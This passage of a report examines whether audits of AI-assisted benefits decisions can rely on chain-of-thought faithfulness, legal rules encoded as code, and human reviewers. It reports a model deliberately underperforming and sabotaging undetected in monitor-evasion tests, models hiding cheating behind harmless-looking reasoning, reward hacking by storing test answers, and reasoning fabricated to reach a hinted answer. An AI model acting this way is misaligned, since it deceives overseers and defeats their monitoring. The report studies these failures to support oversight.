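Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by the panel's method and seventh by Claude's, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. The results differed most for hints that gave someone's opinion, where the panel's method counted 97.3% of texts as faithful and Claude's counted 53.9%. In 883 of those cases, only the panel's method counted the text as faithful, and in two, only Claude's did.

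The dispute is over whether a justification is faithful if it only mentions a factor. A justification might note the household's high risk score and then go straight to the income calculation, with no indication that the score decided anything. An agency that buys a model with a "95% faithful" rating should therefore ask whether the rating counts such cases as faithful. Chen and colleagues found 39% for DeepSeek-R1, but they used different prompts and another version of the model, which may explain part of the gap between 39% and 94.8%.

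### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests exaggerate the problem. A neural network does many calculations at once, and a short text has to leave most of them out. In their view, a text that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful.

The tests were run mostly on small models. By the hint test, at least 80% of the reasoning texts were unfaithful. But replacing those texts with three dots, or training the model to forget individual steps, often changed the answer. For some models, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test passed one of these other tests.

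Researchers also asked three small models for more than one text. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned it in at least one of 16 attempts nearly 90% of the time. The other two stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly helped any of the three when the hint was in the question's metadata or formatting. Even the best result gives an auditor little assurance, because the case file normally contains only one text. If every text had the same chance of mentioning the hint, a 13% chance would be enough to reach nearly 90% over 16 attempts.

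Their last experiment removed the hint from the question but kept the reasoning the model had written under its influence. The hinted answer still became more likely, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint, so the text itself helped cause the answer. For an audit, this may be worse than reasoning that has no effect on the answer. A high risk score might lead a model to read the man's remark that his benefit "might end" as a sign that it would continue. Each later step would follow from that reading and affect the decision, but the written reasoning would never mention the score.

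Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to detect mentions of the hint. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated the main comparisons on texts that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

Barez and colleagues cite this work and agree that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they think any notable amount of it is still dangerous. They also accept that unfaithful text can still be informative. A doctor can check a diagnosis against the textbook reasoning a model supplies, even if the model copied the diagnosis from a similar case. A monitor looking for misconduct only needs the text to contain some sign of it. The danger is that readers trust the text too much and miss errors that only the model's actual computation would reveal.

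Barez and colleagues give three reasons to hold a model to a higher standard than a caseworker, even though people also give reasons that are not their real ones. People in critical jobs can be cross-examined against documents, developers may train models, even by accident, to hide their aims, and it is acceptable to inspect a model's internals but not a person's thoughts. The first reason is weaker in a benefits office, where an auditor can check a model's claims against the same case file as a caseworker's.

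### Checking the account against the model's internals

An **attribution graph** maps how a model reached one answer. Its points are features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that researchers can roughly label. Each link is an estimate of how much one feature contributed to the next. Researchers can then suppress a feature to see whether the answer changes.

Lindsey and colleagues used such graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Some features worked like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, while others calculated. When they asked the model how it had found the sum, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one, which was not the method it had used.

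This famous case would rarely matter to an auditor, because the sum is right either way and the model described its method only when asked afterwards, not in a chain of thought before the answer. Another of their examples is more worrying. They gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but the graph showed that it had started from the hint and invented an intermediate value that would lead there. Similarly, if a supervisor noted that a benefits case should close, a model could choose an estimate of working hours that puts the income over the limit. The arithmetic would be correct, but a graph might show that the note had led to the estimate.

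Graphs of a model's computation are hard to use in an ordinary audit. According to Barez and colleagues, the detailed methods need a lot of computing, do not scale to the most capable models, and can be hard even for experts to interpret. Most analyse one token at a time, whereas a reason spans many words. If researchers block one path through the network, another may take over, so a factor can matter even when suppressing it does not change the output.

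Methods that need less computation also reveal less about a decision. A **probe** is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity. Scalena and colleagues built one that estimates whether the model has settled on its final answer, but it can't show why the model settled on that answer. The probe needs only one pass through the text, whereas their truncation test needs a separate run for each sentence. Stopping the models when the probe detected a settled answer shortened their reasoning by up to 55%, with little loss of accuracy.

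Barez and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the work of checking whether the written steps caused the answer. Researchers could train another model to recognise texts whose steps did not, though it might learn only superficial signs. Or developers could build networks with far fewer connections, which are easier to trace. This applies Rudin's argument to language models, but the drawback is much greater than for scorecards, because such a network must be far larger to match an ordinary one.

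### What developers disclosed in 2026

OpenAI's December 2025 study found most models fairly monitorable, but the company reported a decline in monitorability when it released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the model controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed it to evade monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports significantly lower monitorability "across most output token lengths", so shorter reasoning is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

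OpenAI found no sign that GPT-6 Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. It also reported that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If a monitor that reads the chain of thought raised those flags, less informative reasoning could explain part of the drop. An update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability.

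*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects similar statements made by other developers up to mid-October. Google DeepMind called the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models", although its reasoning remained legible. Anthropic raised concerns about its most powerful models and reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its chain of thought than Claude Mythos Preview. But Gemini 4 Argon had no more control over its chain of thought than Gemini 3.1 Pro once the testers adjusted for length, and Anthropic reported less unfaithful thinking in its more powerful models in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

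Most of these tests concern models instructed to hide something, which is unusual in a benefits office. A model's ability to work without written reasoning matters more there. OpenAI said that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without any chain of thought "is greatly expanded". When a model can complete a task this way, its answer need not depend on any reasoning it does write.

News reports suggested that GPT-6 Astra has a looped design, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. A looped model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes each token, so it can do more computation that does not appear in its written reasoning. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* tested whether looping makes reasoning harder to monitor, using Ouro, a family of small open models that let researchers choose the number of loops.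 On logic questions with instructions to conceal a clue, increasing the loops from four to eight lowered one model's monitorability score from 77.9% to 41.8%. Scores on five of the eight tasks hardly changed, and looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary ones of similar size or depth. Some research models reason in internal states without any text, but nobody has confirmed that a leading commercial model does so.

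Davies and Bearman propose that developers report five indicators for each major model:

| Indicator | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Access | Raw reasoning for qualified outsiders, with relevant details of the model's design |
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the reasoning, from 0 to 4 |
| Faithfulness | Results of several tests, such as planted hints, altered steps and paraphrases |
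| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitor |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with actions alone |

In the paraphrase test, researchers reword the model's reasoning while keeping its meaning. If the model then does worse, it was relying on something in the exact wording that a reader could not see.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have together reported all five indicators, but each has reported only some of them. They also use different tests, so an agency can't compare their models. Access to the reasoning matters most, because outsiders can't check the other four results without it. Disclosure alone may not stop the decline, since OpenAI published its findings and released the model anyway.

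### Training models to give truer accounts

Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks honest can backfire. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which models trained against a monitor learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat. Newer methods aim to tie the answer more closely to the written reasoning without showing the model what would pass a monitor.

Jia and colleagues changed how training adjusts the network so that the model learns to reach its answer through the written steps instead of directly from the prompt. They gave a small model arithmetic problems with a "professor's" guess that was right 75% of the time. After ordinary training, the model scored about 75% by following the guess, which it seldom mentioned. With the new methods, it mentioned the guess much more often. In another experiment, models learned to cheat at repairing code by storing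 the answers to the visible tests. Three of the four new methods made the cheating show up in the written reasoning, but the models continued to cheat.

The most encouraging test used a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems without hints. When the researchers added wrong hints, the model followed them about as often as a model with ordinary training, but its written reasoning reflected the hint in about 90% of those cases. A benefits model trained this way might still use the risk score, but its written reasoning would be more likely to show an auditor that it had.

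Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning for how much it reveals about the output beyond what the prompt does. They first trained a 120-billion-parameter model to write less, which lowered its rating for coverage and legibility on science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their method recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered only 24% of the corresponding loss on competition mathematics.

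They also trained a smaller model that had already learned to conceal its cheating. After the training, a monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating, up from 1.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Anwar and colleagues found that such gains go together with better faithfulness. Both studies used open models no larger than 120 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the methods would work on the commercial models that an agency might buy.

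### Questions that do not depend on faithfulness

An auditor can check the facts, the rule, the inference and the integrity of the record without knowing whether the written reasoning shows what produced the decision. At least in a case like the one in San Diego, the auditor can also check whether the stated grounds are legally sufficient without knowing this. The hearing official there did not need to know what the caseworker had been thinking, and would not have needed to know what happened inside a model if one had made the decision.

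Regulation B and the GDPR both require the actual reasons for a decision, so a lender that copied its reasons from a chain of thought could not be confident of meeting either standard without testing them. Similarly, an auditor who suspects that age influenced the decision would learn more from paired tests that vary only age than from the fact that the model's written reasoning doesn't mention it.

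Faithfulness also matters more when the law leaves room for judgment. Two careful caseworkers could disagree about whether a benefit that "might end" is too uncertain to count as income, and a model could write acceptable grounds for either answer. If a risk score or the man's age determined which answer the model gave, an auditor could check the stated facts, rule and inference and find no error.

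## Can legal rules be turned into logic without changing their meaning?

Someone encoding California's rule against counting uncertain income could create a true-or-false variable called IncomeIsUncertain, and a logic solver would apply the rule perfectly. But a caseworker or a language model would still have to decide, without help from the logic, whether an unemployment benefit that "might end" makes the variable true for the man in San Diego.

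Sceptics think law is full of such judgments, and that encoding it therefore either changes its meaning or leaves out the difficult part. Supporters of encoding point out that many rules, such as the $2,082 limit, already resemble a computer program, and that agencies turn them into software anyway, usually out of public view. The movement to produce official versions of legislation that computers can run is called Rules as Code. According to the OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026), Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand have explored different forms of it since 2020. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) reports that people used to regard encoding as largely literal translation, and that researchers now question this.

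It is hard to test whether a text and its encoding have the same meaning. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, a review of 81 papers by Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, distinguishes the equivalence of two expressions from the approximate test for it that a computer can run. For legal rules, the usual tests are whether several encoders agree and whether the code gives the right answer in known cases. A wrong encoding can pass both. For example, code that leaves out an exception will still give the right answer in every case that doesn't involve the exception.

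### Open texture

*The Concept of Law* (1961), by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, gives the best-known account of why legal words are hard to define. Hart thought that general words have a core of settled meaning and a fringe of doubtful cases, a feature he called **open texture**. For example, a rule banning vehicles from a park clearly covers a car, but people could reasonably disagree about whether it covers a child's electric toy car or a pair of roller skates.

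Careful drafting reduces open texture but can't remove it. Drafters cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in cases they never imagined. When a case like the toy car arises, someone has to weigh a child's enjoyment against other people's peace and quiet. Hart did not think drafters should try to settle everything beforehand, because the rule would then cover some cases they would later want to leave out.

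An encoder could define a vehicle as anything with a motor. This would make the rule exact, but it would also ban motorised wheelchairs and allow a horse and cart, which is probably not what the council meant. Or the encoder could leave "is a vehicle" as a variable for a person to fill in. This preserves the rule's meaning but leaves almost no reasoning for the solver to do.

Even when a rule uses precise numbers, which number applies can depend on an open-textured word. The CalFresh income limit rises with household size, and federal rules define a household partly as people who live together and customarily buy food and prepare meals together. Two flatmates who share dinner three nights a week might be one household or two, depending on how "customarily" is interpreted. An encoding can represent the limit for each household size exactly and still apply the wrong one to the flatmates.

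### Rules that contradict their exceptions

Exceptions cause a different problem, which better logic can solve. US tax law lets people who sell their main home keep up to $250,000 of the profit free of income tax. For many married couples who file a joint return, the cap is $500,000. An encoder who translated each sentence separately would write:

1. If someone sells a main home, the cap is $250,000.
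2. If a qualifying couple sells a main home and files jointly, the cap is $500,000.

Such a couple meets both conditions, so their cap would have to be both $250,000 and $500,000. A lawyer reads the second sentence as replacing the first, but in ordinary logic an "if-then" rule has only the exceptions written into it. The contradiction also makes the solver's other conclusions about the couple worthless, because anything follows from contradictory statements, including both that they owe tax and that they don't.

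The encoder could add "and is not part of a qualifying couple filing jointly" to the first rule. This works in a small example, but statutes often put exceptions many pages from the general rule. The encoder would have to find them all and rewrite the general rule whenever the legislature added another. The solver would also need proof that the couple exception did not apply before it could derive any cap for a single seller.

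**Default logic** handles exceptions more naturally. A rule in this logic has the form

a : b / c

which means that if a is true, and b is consistent with everything known, then c follows. For the home sale, a is "sells a main home", b is "is not part of a qualifying couple filing jointly" and c is "the cap is $250,000". If nothing in the file indicates a joint return, the rule gives $250,000. If the file contains one, b is no longer consistent with the facts, so the general rule does not apply and the exception supplies the $500,000. In ordinary logic, a new fact never removes a conclusion. In default logic it can, as it can in law.

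Computer scientists and lawyers built the programming language Catala on a version of default logic that ranks rules by priority. *Catala* (2021) reports the same pattern of a general case followed by exceptions in other parts of US law and in other legal systems. An encoder can write the exception separately, so the code can follow the order of the statute and a lawyer can compare the two passage by passage. The language's designers tested it on several legal texts, including the home-sale rule. *Catala* also describes a computer-checked proof that the core steps of translating Catala programs into runnable code are correct, but the proof does not show that the encoder read the statute correctly.

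Defaults also make it important to decide who has to prove what. If a claimant's exemption is missing from the file, the program treats her as having none, a weakness shared by the British Nationality Act program. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes PROLEG, a language that uses defaults to represent burdens of proof. In a benefits office, the person encoding the rules would have to know whether the law expects the claimant to prove an exemption or the agency to ask about it.

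### An airline's refund policy

Amazon's ARc, which translates a written policy into logic and checks a chatbot's answers against it, ran into this problem with Ryanair's refund policy. The policy begins with the broad statement that passengers get no refund if their flight operated and they did not travel. Further on, it lists special circumstances in which they do, such as being denied boarding. ARc translated these as two plain implications:

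- If the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, the passenger is not eligible for a refund.
- If the airline denied the passenger boarding, the passenger is eligible for a refund.

An and colleagues then tested a correct answer, which said that a passenger denied boarding on a flight that operated could get a refund. ARc returned the verdict "Impossible" because no such passenger could exist under the translated rules. They found that ARc often missed exceptions that were in a different section of the document from the rules they modify. ARc also listed the two conflicting rules, so a person could see what needed fixing.

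Other problems were in the policy itself. It states that passengers "may be entitled" to a refund if their departure is delayed by at least five hours, but it doesn't specify whether this covers passengers who waited and then took the flight. Either reading can be written in logic without contradiction. The policy is also unclear about what happens if someone dies on the day of travel instead of before it. If a language model picks a reading in such cases, it sets policy that only someone who can speak for the airline has the authority to set.

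An and colleagues spent several person-hours revising the translated policy by hand and compared the two versions on 62 test items. The items were statements from the policy, questions and answers written by a language model, and others written by three people.

| | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved (of 44) | 11 | 20 |
| Wrong answers approved (of 18) | 2 | 0 |
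| Recall | 25.0% | 45.5% |
| Soundness, as Amazon defines it | 96.8% | 100% |

The revision clearly helped, but the 100% figure is based on only 18 wrong answers. A system that approved 15% of wrong answers would have about a one in twenty chance of approving none of 18. Only about a third of the items were kept out of the revision process, so some of the improvement may come from fixing cases that were also in the test. The revised system also still failed to approve more than half of the correct answers.

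### Several people encode the same statute

*Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-week experiment in which people with legal training separately encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act. The experiment tested whether they would produce similar code, as would be expected if legal rules had one obvious translation. Their work became more alike when they agreed on the key legal terms before they started.

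A follow-up article, *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023), reports that manual and automated checks of whether the code followed the programming language's conventions also increased the similarity. But the coders still had trouble with grammatically ambiguous sentences and with provisions that depended on other parts of the Act or on other texts. These difficulties required legal judgment as well as technical checks.

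Comparing code can exaggerate how much coders disagree, though. One coder might use a single variable for "copies an article for research" where another uses two, and their programs could still produce the same decision in every case. Comparing the programs' decisions would be fairer.

*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) made this comparison with language models instead of people. Nine models each encoded ten provisions of EU law, including the GDPR's Article 22 on automated decisions. One of the nine, Claude Opus 4.6, also matched the concepts across all the encodings of each provision. A solver then compared the encodings in pairs, searching for every combination of facts that would give different results. Of the 304 pairs with enough in common to compare, about half gave different results for at least one combination. Encodings that shared more concepts were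 no more likely to agree. The study does not show how often these combinations occur in practice, so two encodings that differ may still treat most actual cases alike.

One disagreement concerned Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans certain systems that sort people by race using biometric data. The ban has an exception that mentions both lawfully acquired data and law enforcement. Vernie and Grabmair had a model turn the disagreement into a concrete case about a system sold to national police forces. Four of the encodings allowed the system because they treated law enforcement as a separate exception, and the other four banned it because they also required the data to have been lawfully acquired. Lawyers dispute the same point. The European Commission reads the passage as a single exception with law enforcement as one example, while civil-society groups have argued that the wording supports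 a narrower reading.

Another disagreement came from a plain mistake. Under EU rules on unfair contract terms, a supplier who claims that a term was individually negotiated has to prove it. The model Kimi K2.5 required two conditions for a term to count as not negotiated, when either was enough. Kimi and GLM-5.1, one of the models that got this right, both made another mistake about the same article, and comparing their encodings could not reveal it because they agreed. ARc's safeguard, which requires three translations to match, has the same weakness. The models in the study saw only the text of each provision, without the definitions, guidelines and court decisions that a lawyer would consult.

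### Language models and tax law

*Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) reports anecdotal evidence that an experienced coder can encode only four or five pages of law a day, so a language model that did this reliably would save a lot of work. Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025), in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, built a benchmark for translating tax law into Catala for this reason. Researchers often use tax law because it contains many numbers and has checkable answers.

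The standard test is SARA, which contains nine sections of the US tax code and 376 invented cases. Experts have translated all of it into the logic language Prolog. In 100 of the cases, the task is to calculate the tax that someone owes. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tried several ways of solving these 100:

| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
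|---|---|---|---|
| o3 calculates the tax itself | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| o3 translates the rules and the case | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| GPT-5 calculates the tax itself | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5 translates the rules and the case | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5 translates only the case, using the experts' rules | 86 | 9 | 5 |

Translating the rules helped o3 but not GPT-5, whose programs often failed to run. GPT-5 did best when it was given a statute already encoded by experts and five similar cases they had translated. Jurayj and colleagues estimated what each method would cost in penalties, overpaid tax and referrals to a professional. GPT-5's best method cost an estimated $15.78 a case on average, compared with the $270 an average American spends on filing taxes.

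These results provide little evidence about open texture. SARA's creators edited the statutes to make them self-contained and unambiguous, so they had already done the interpretation before any model was given the text.

Models may also do well on SARA because it was in their training data. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick the original wording of SARA cases from a set of paraphrases. Several newer models picked it far more often than they would have by chance. The researchers then changed the numbers in the rules and cases, and compared models that answered directly with models that translated each case into a form the experts' Prolog rules could use. The table gives GPT-5's accuracy on yes-or-no questions.

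| Questions | Answering directly | Translating the case |
|---|---|---|
| With calculations, original figures | 98% | 95% |
| With calculations, new figures in rules and cases | 73% | 95% |
| About concepts, such as who is a dependent | 90% | 81% |

The second row is encouraging for anyone encoding the CalFresh limits, which change every October. An agency can update a number in a set of rules and expect the solver to use it, whereas a model that reasons on its own may be less dependable with unfamiliar figures. The last row is less encouraging because GPT-5 did better on questions about concepts with the statute's own words than with the experts' logic, as did every other model in the comparison. One possible reason is that translating a case into a fixed set of terms loses some of its meaning.

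The best recent results come from tax forms. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models turn US tax forms and their instructions into code, with a separate function for each box on the form. Their system ran the code on sample returns, found the boxes with wrong values and had the model rewrite only those functions. It then tested the finished code on returns that accountants had prepared independently. For the 2025 tax year, GPT-6 got 38% of returns entirely right when it calculated them itself, and 66% when it could also search the web. The code it wrote got 95% right before repairs and 100% after. Judging by the percentages, the direct calculations were probably tested on about 50 returns and the code on about 40, but that difference is too small to explain the gap. Code written by Claude Opus 5.5 got only 85% right with the same repair method.

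Even perfect scores leave parts of such a program untested. The accountants' returns exercised about 73% of the branches in the 2025 code, which are the paths it can take depending on the taxpayer's situation. Han and colleagues therefore sampled 50 boxes and tried to prove that Claude Opus 5.5's code matched a reference version on every possible input. They succeeded for 43. The model had made a mistake in six of the other seven. In the last, the model's code was correct, but the reference version gave some widowed taxpayers a figure of $400,000 where the instructions specify $200,000.

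Han and colleagues chose forms because they need much less interpretation than statutes. Tax agency officials have already settled many of the law's ambiguities and written the result as instructions for ordinary people. But forms carry less legal authority than statutes, and code that reproduces a form perfectly will also reproduce any mistake the agency made about the law. Translating statutes directly has worked less well. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) describes model-written Prolog for the US tax code as usable, but says it contained many errors and depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

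Laws also change, and the newest version doesn't always apply. For example, a new limit may cover only applications made after a certain date, while older cases stay under the previous rule. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) examines these transitional provisions and warns that code based only on the text in force will get some of these cases wrong. It also cites a study in which language models asked to apply a single amendment to a German statute produced exactly the right text only half the time.

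### Robodebt

The most notorious case of an encoded benefits rule is an Australian scheme known as Robodebt. From 2015 to 2019, the government used software to look for people it had overpaid. The rule was easy to understand. The software compared a person's annual earnings, as recorded by the tax office, with what the person had reported while on benefits. If the two didn't match, it sent the person a request for an explanation. If the person did not reply or could not produce old payslips, the software spread the annual earnings evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from that.

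Australian law based these benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. In an invented example, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights. She earns nothing in those fortnights, so she is entitled to the full $500 each time and owes nothing. The software would instead average her annual earnings of $19,500 to $750 a fortnight, which would reduce her entitlement to $175. It would then demand $325 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $4,225 in all.

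In November 2019, the Federal Court declared, with the government's agreement, that a debt based on averaging was invalid, because an average could not establish that the woman in the case owed the money. In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement and found that the government had wrongly claimed about $1.7 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about $751 million of it. He called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called it "neither fair nor legal" and found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation.

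An auditor who checked one of these debts against the department's rule might have found nothing wrong, because the tax office's total was normally accurate, the division was correct and the software treated everyone alike. In April 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman similarly examined the business rules behind the system and was satisfied that the debts were accurate on the information the department had. A logic solver would also have approved the debts if its policy model had contained the averaging rule. Checking a decision against an encoded rule can show that the decision is lawful only if the rule has legal authority, which the solver cannot provide.

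The auditor would not have noticed the problem from the arithmetic either. San Diego County also used an average when it multiplied two-weekly payments by 2.167 to get a monthly figure, but US food-benefit rules expressly allow this. An auditor has to read the legislation to tell the lawful average from the unlawful one.

Supporters of encoding can fairly argue that the law behind Robodebt could have been translated into logic. The legislation was clear on the main point, but the department encoded a convenient substitute for it. A faithful encoding would have required the income for each fortnight, which an annual total doesn't contain, so a solver could not have concluded that a debt existed.

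### What encoders propose

Some encoders want governments to write the law and the code together. If a drafter had tried to encode the airline's five-hour clause before publishing it, the missing condition would have been hard to overlook, and the people with authority to decide it would have been present. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that government programmes in New Zealand, France and Germany use visual decision-tree tools to analyse legislation. Drafting law and code together should help with ambiguity and missing exceptions, but much less with open texture, because writing code does not make a drafter better at imagining future cases. It also raises the question of which version prevails if a court later finds that the text and the code differ.

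Another proposal is to publish encodings so that outsiders can challenge them. In a 2022 article summarised on TaxProf Blog, the law professor Sarah Lawsky argues that tax law written in Catala could make the government more accountable than the current mix of forms, worksheets and secret programs. Matthew Waddington, a legislative drafter quoted by COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, suggests that Rules as Code is "not really about automating legal decisions". He wants the code to be traceable to the legislation and free of added assumptions about procedure. Averaging was such an assumption, and it had no source in the legislation.

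Publication works only if someone with power responds to the challenge. Journalists, lawyers and welfare groups were publicly criticising averaging by early 2017, and a tribunal member ruled against it that March. The tribunal did not publish decisions made at that member's level, and the department did not appeal, which would have brought the question before a higher body. The scheme continued for more than two years after the ruling.

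Encoders can also leave open-textured terms for people to decide, as the British Nationality Act program did with the requirement of good character. A newer language, s(LAW), represents ambiguity and official discretion by returning several answers, one for each way of resolving the doubtful point. An agency could also require a named caseworker to fill in each open-textured variable and give a reason. In the San Diego case, the record would have contained the caseworker's name and an entry such as "unemployment benefit not uncertain in June: official payment report, no end date on file". The man could have disputed that entry at his hearing, and an auditor could have compared it with the same caseworker's entries for other people.

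Having a caseworker judge whether a legal term applies, and enter the answer for the solver to use, keeps the law's meaning intact, but the proof then covers less of the decision. In a straightforward income case, the solver would still do most of the reasoning. If the dispute were about whether two flatmates customarily share meals, the caseworker's entry would practically decide the case, and the solver would only confirm that the right income limit followed from it.

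## Can auditors find errors with the evidence they are given?

A caseworker filling in an entry such as "unemployment benefit not uncertain in June" may see a model's suggested answer and its reasons, and an auditor may later read both. Researchers can measure whether either of them would notice a mistake by giving people a mix of right and wrong outputs, varying the evidence that comes with each one, and counting how many of each kind people accept. Both counts matter, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error but also rejects every correct output.

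### When the suggestion is wrong

The experiment closest to the San Diego case is in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about CalFresh. Caseworkers without help got 49% right. The others saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question, and the researchers set in advance how many suggestions would be wrong. These caseworkers scored 76% when no more than two suggestions were wrong, and 57% when 12 to 21 were.

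Even the worst chatbot therefore helped on average, but a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds on the questions that unaided caseworkers found easiest. Caseworkers also sometimes ignored good advice. On the hardest questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored 65%, compared with 22% for those without one. It seems they often couldn't tell which suggestions to trust. The chatbots gave no reasons for their suggestions, so the study doesn't show whether reasons would have helped.

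Experience only partly protects people from accepting wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, notes that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to check independently. For example, a benefits reviewer can redo the income calculation in a minute, but she might need a day to find out whether a payment report belongs to another man with the same name.

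### What explanations add

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested several kinds of explanation on high school graduates, using problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants could follow an argument but probably could not solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Each group had 25 people.

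| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures support this for the one-sided argument, which led people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones. But the full reasoning helped people recognise right answers and barely changed how many wrong ones they accepted. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against. However, each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a gap of seven points could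 easily be due to chance.

None of the formats made people good reviewers. Suppose an auditor with the acceptance rates in the second row reviewed 1,000 benefits decisions, 50 of them wrong. She would catch 23 of the wrong ones and pass 27. She would also reject about 238 correct decisions, so only one in 11 of her rejections would be justified.

People's opinion of an explanation is a poor guide to its value. Participants rated the one-sided argument, which another model had written afterwards, as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, but the actual reasoning in only 56.5%. Officials can misjudge AI help too. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with staff who decide unemployment claims in Colorado, using a tool that drafted follow-up questions for claimants and employers.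 Staff rated the tool highly, and their work was better than the agency's past records, but it was no better or faster than that of colleagues who did the same test without AI.

The most favourable result for step-by-step explanations among professionals comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Those given GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those given little more than the diagnosis.

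Part of this advantage may come from better diagnoses, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its steps and 75% when it didn't. In cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect, but it still had an advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, radiologists who saw its steps followed it 30.4% of the time, about as often as those who saw the diagnosis alone.

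A third format, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, did much worse. Radiologists followed its top suggestion in 63% to 80% of the cases where that suggestion was wrong. The list gave a reason for each diagnosis but no argument against the leading one, so this result does not necessarily conflict with Palod's result for two-sided arguments.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations helped people answer questions from the American law school admission test. People who saw a language model's explanation got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer. They still corrected fewer than half of the model's wrong answers, but those without an explanation corrected only 27.5%. A question on this test normally contains everything needed to check an argument about it. An auditor who has the regulations and the case file is in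 a similar position, unlike a claimant who has only a letter.

### Finding the steps that mattered

An auditor with little time might want to check only the steps that decided the outcome. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reader could identify these steps. They cut a model's reasoning after each step, let the model finish it 50 times, and measured the share of completions that reached the original answer. They called a step consequential if it changed that share by more than ten percentage points.

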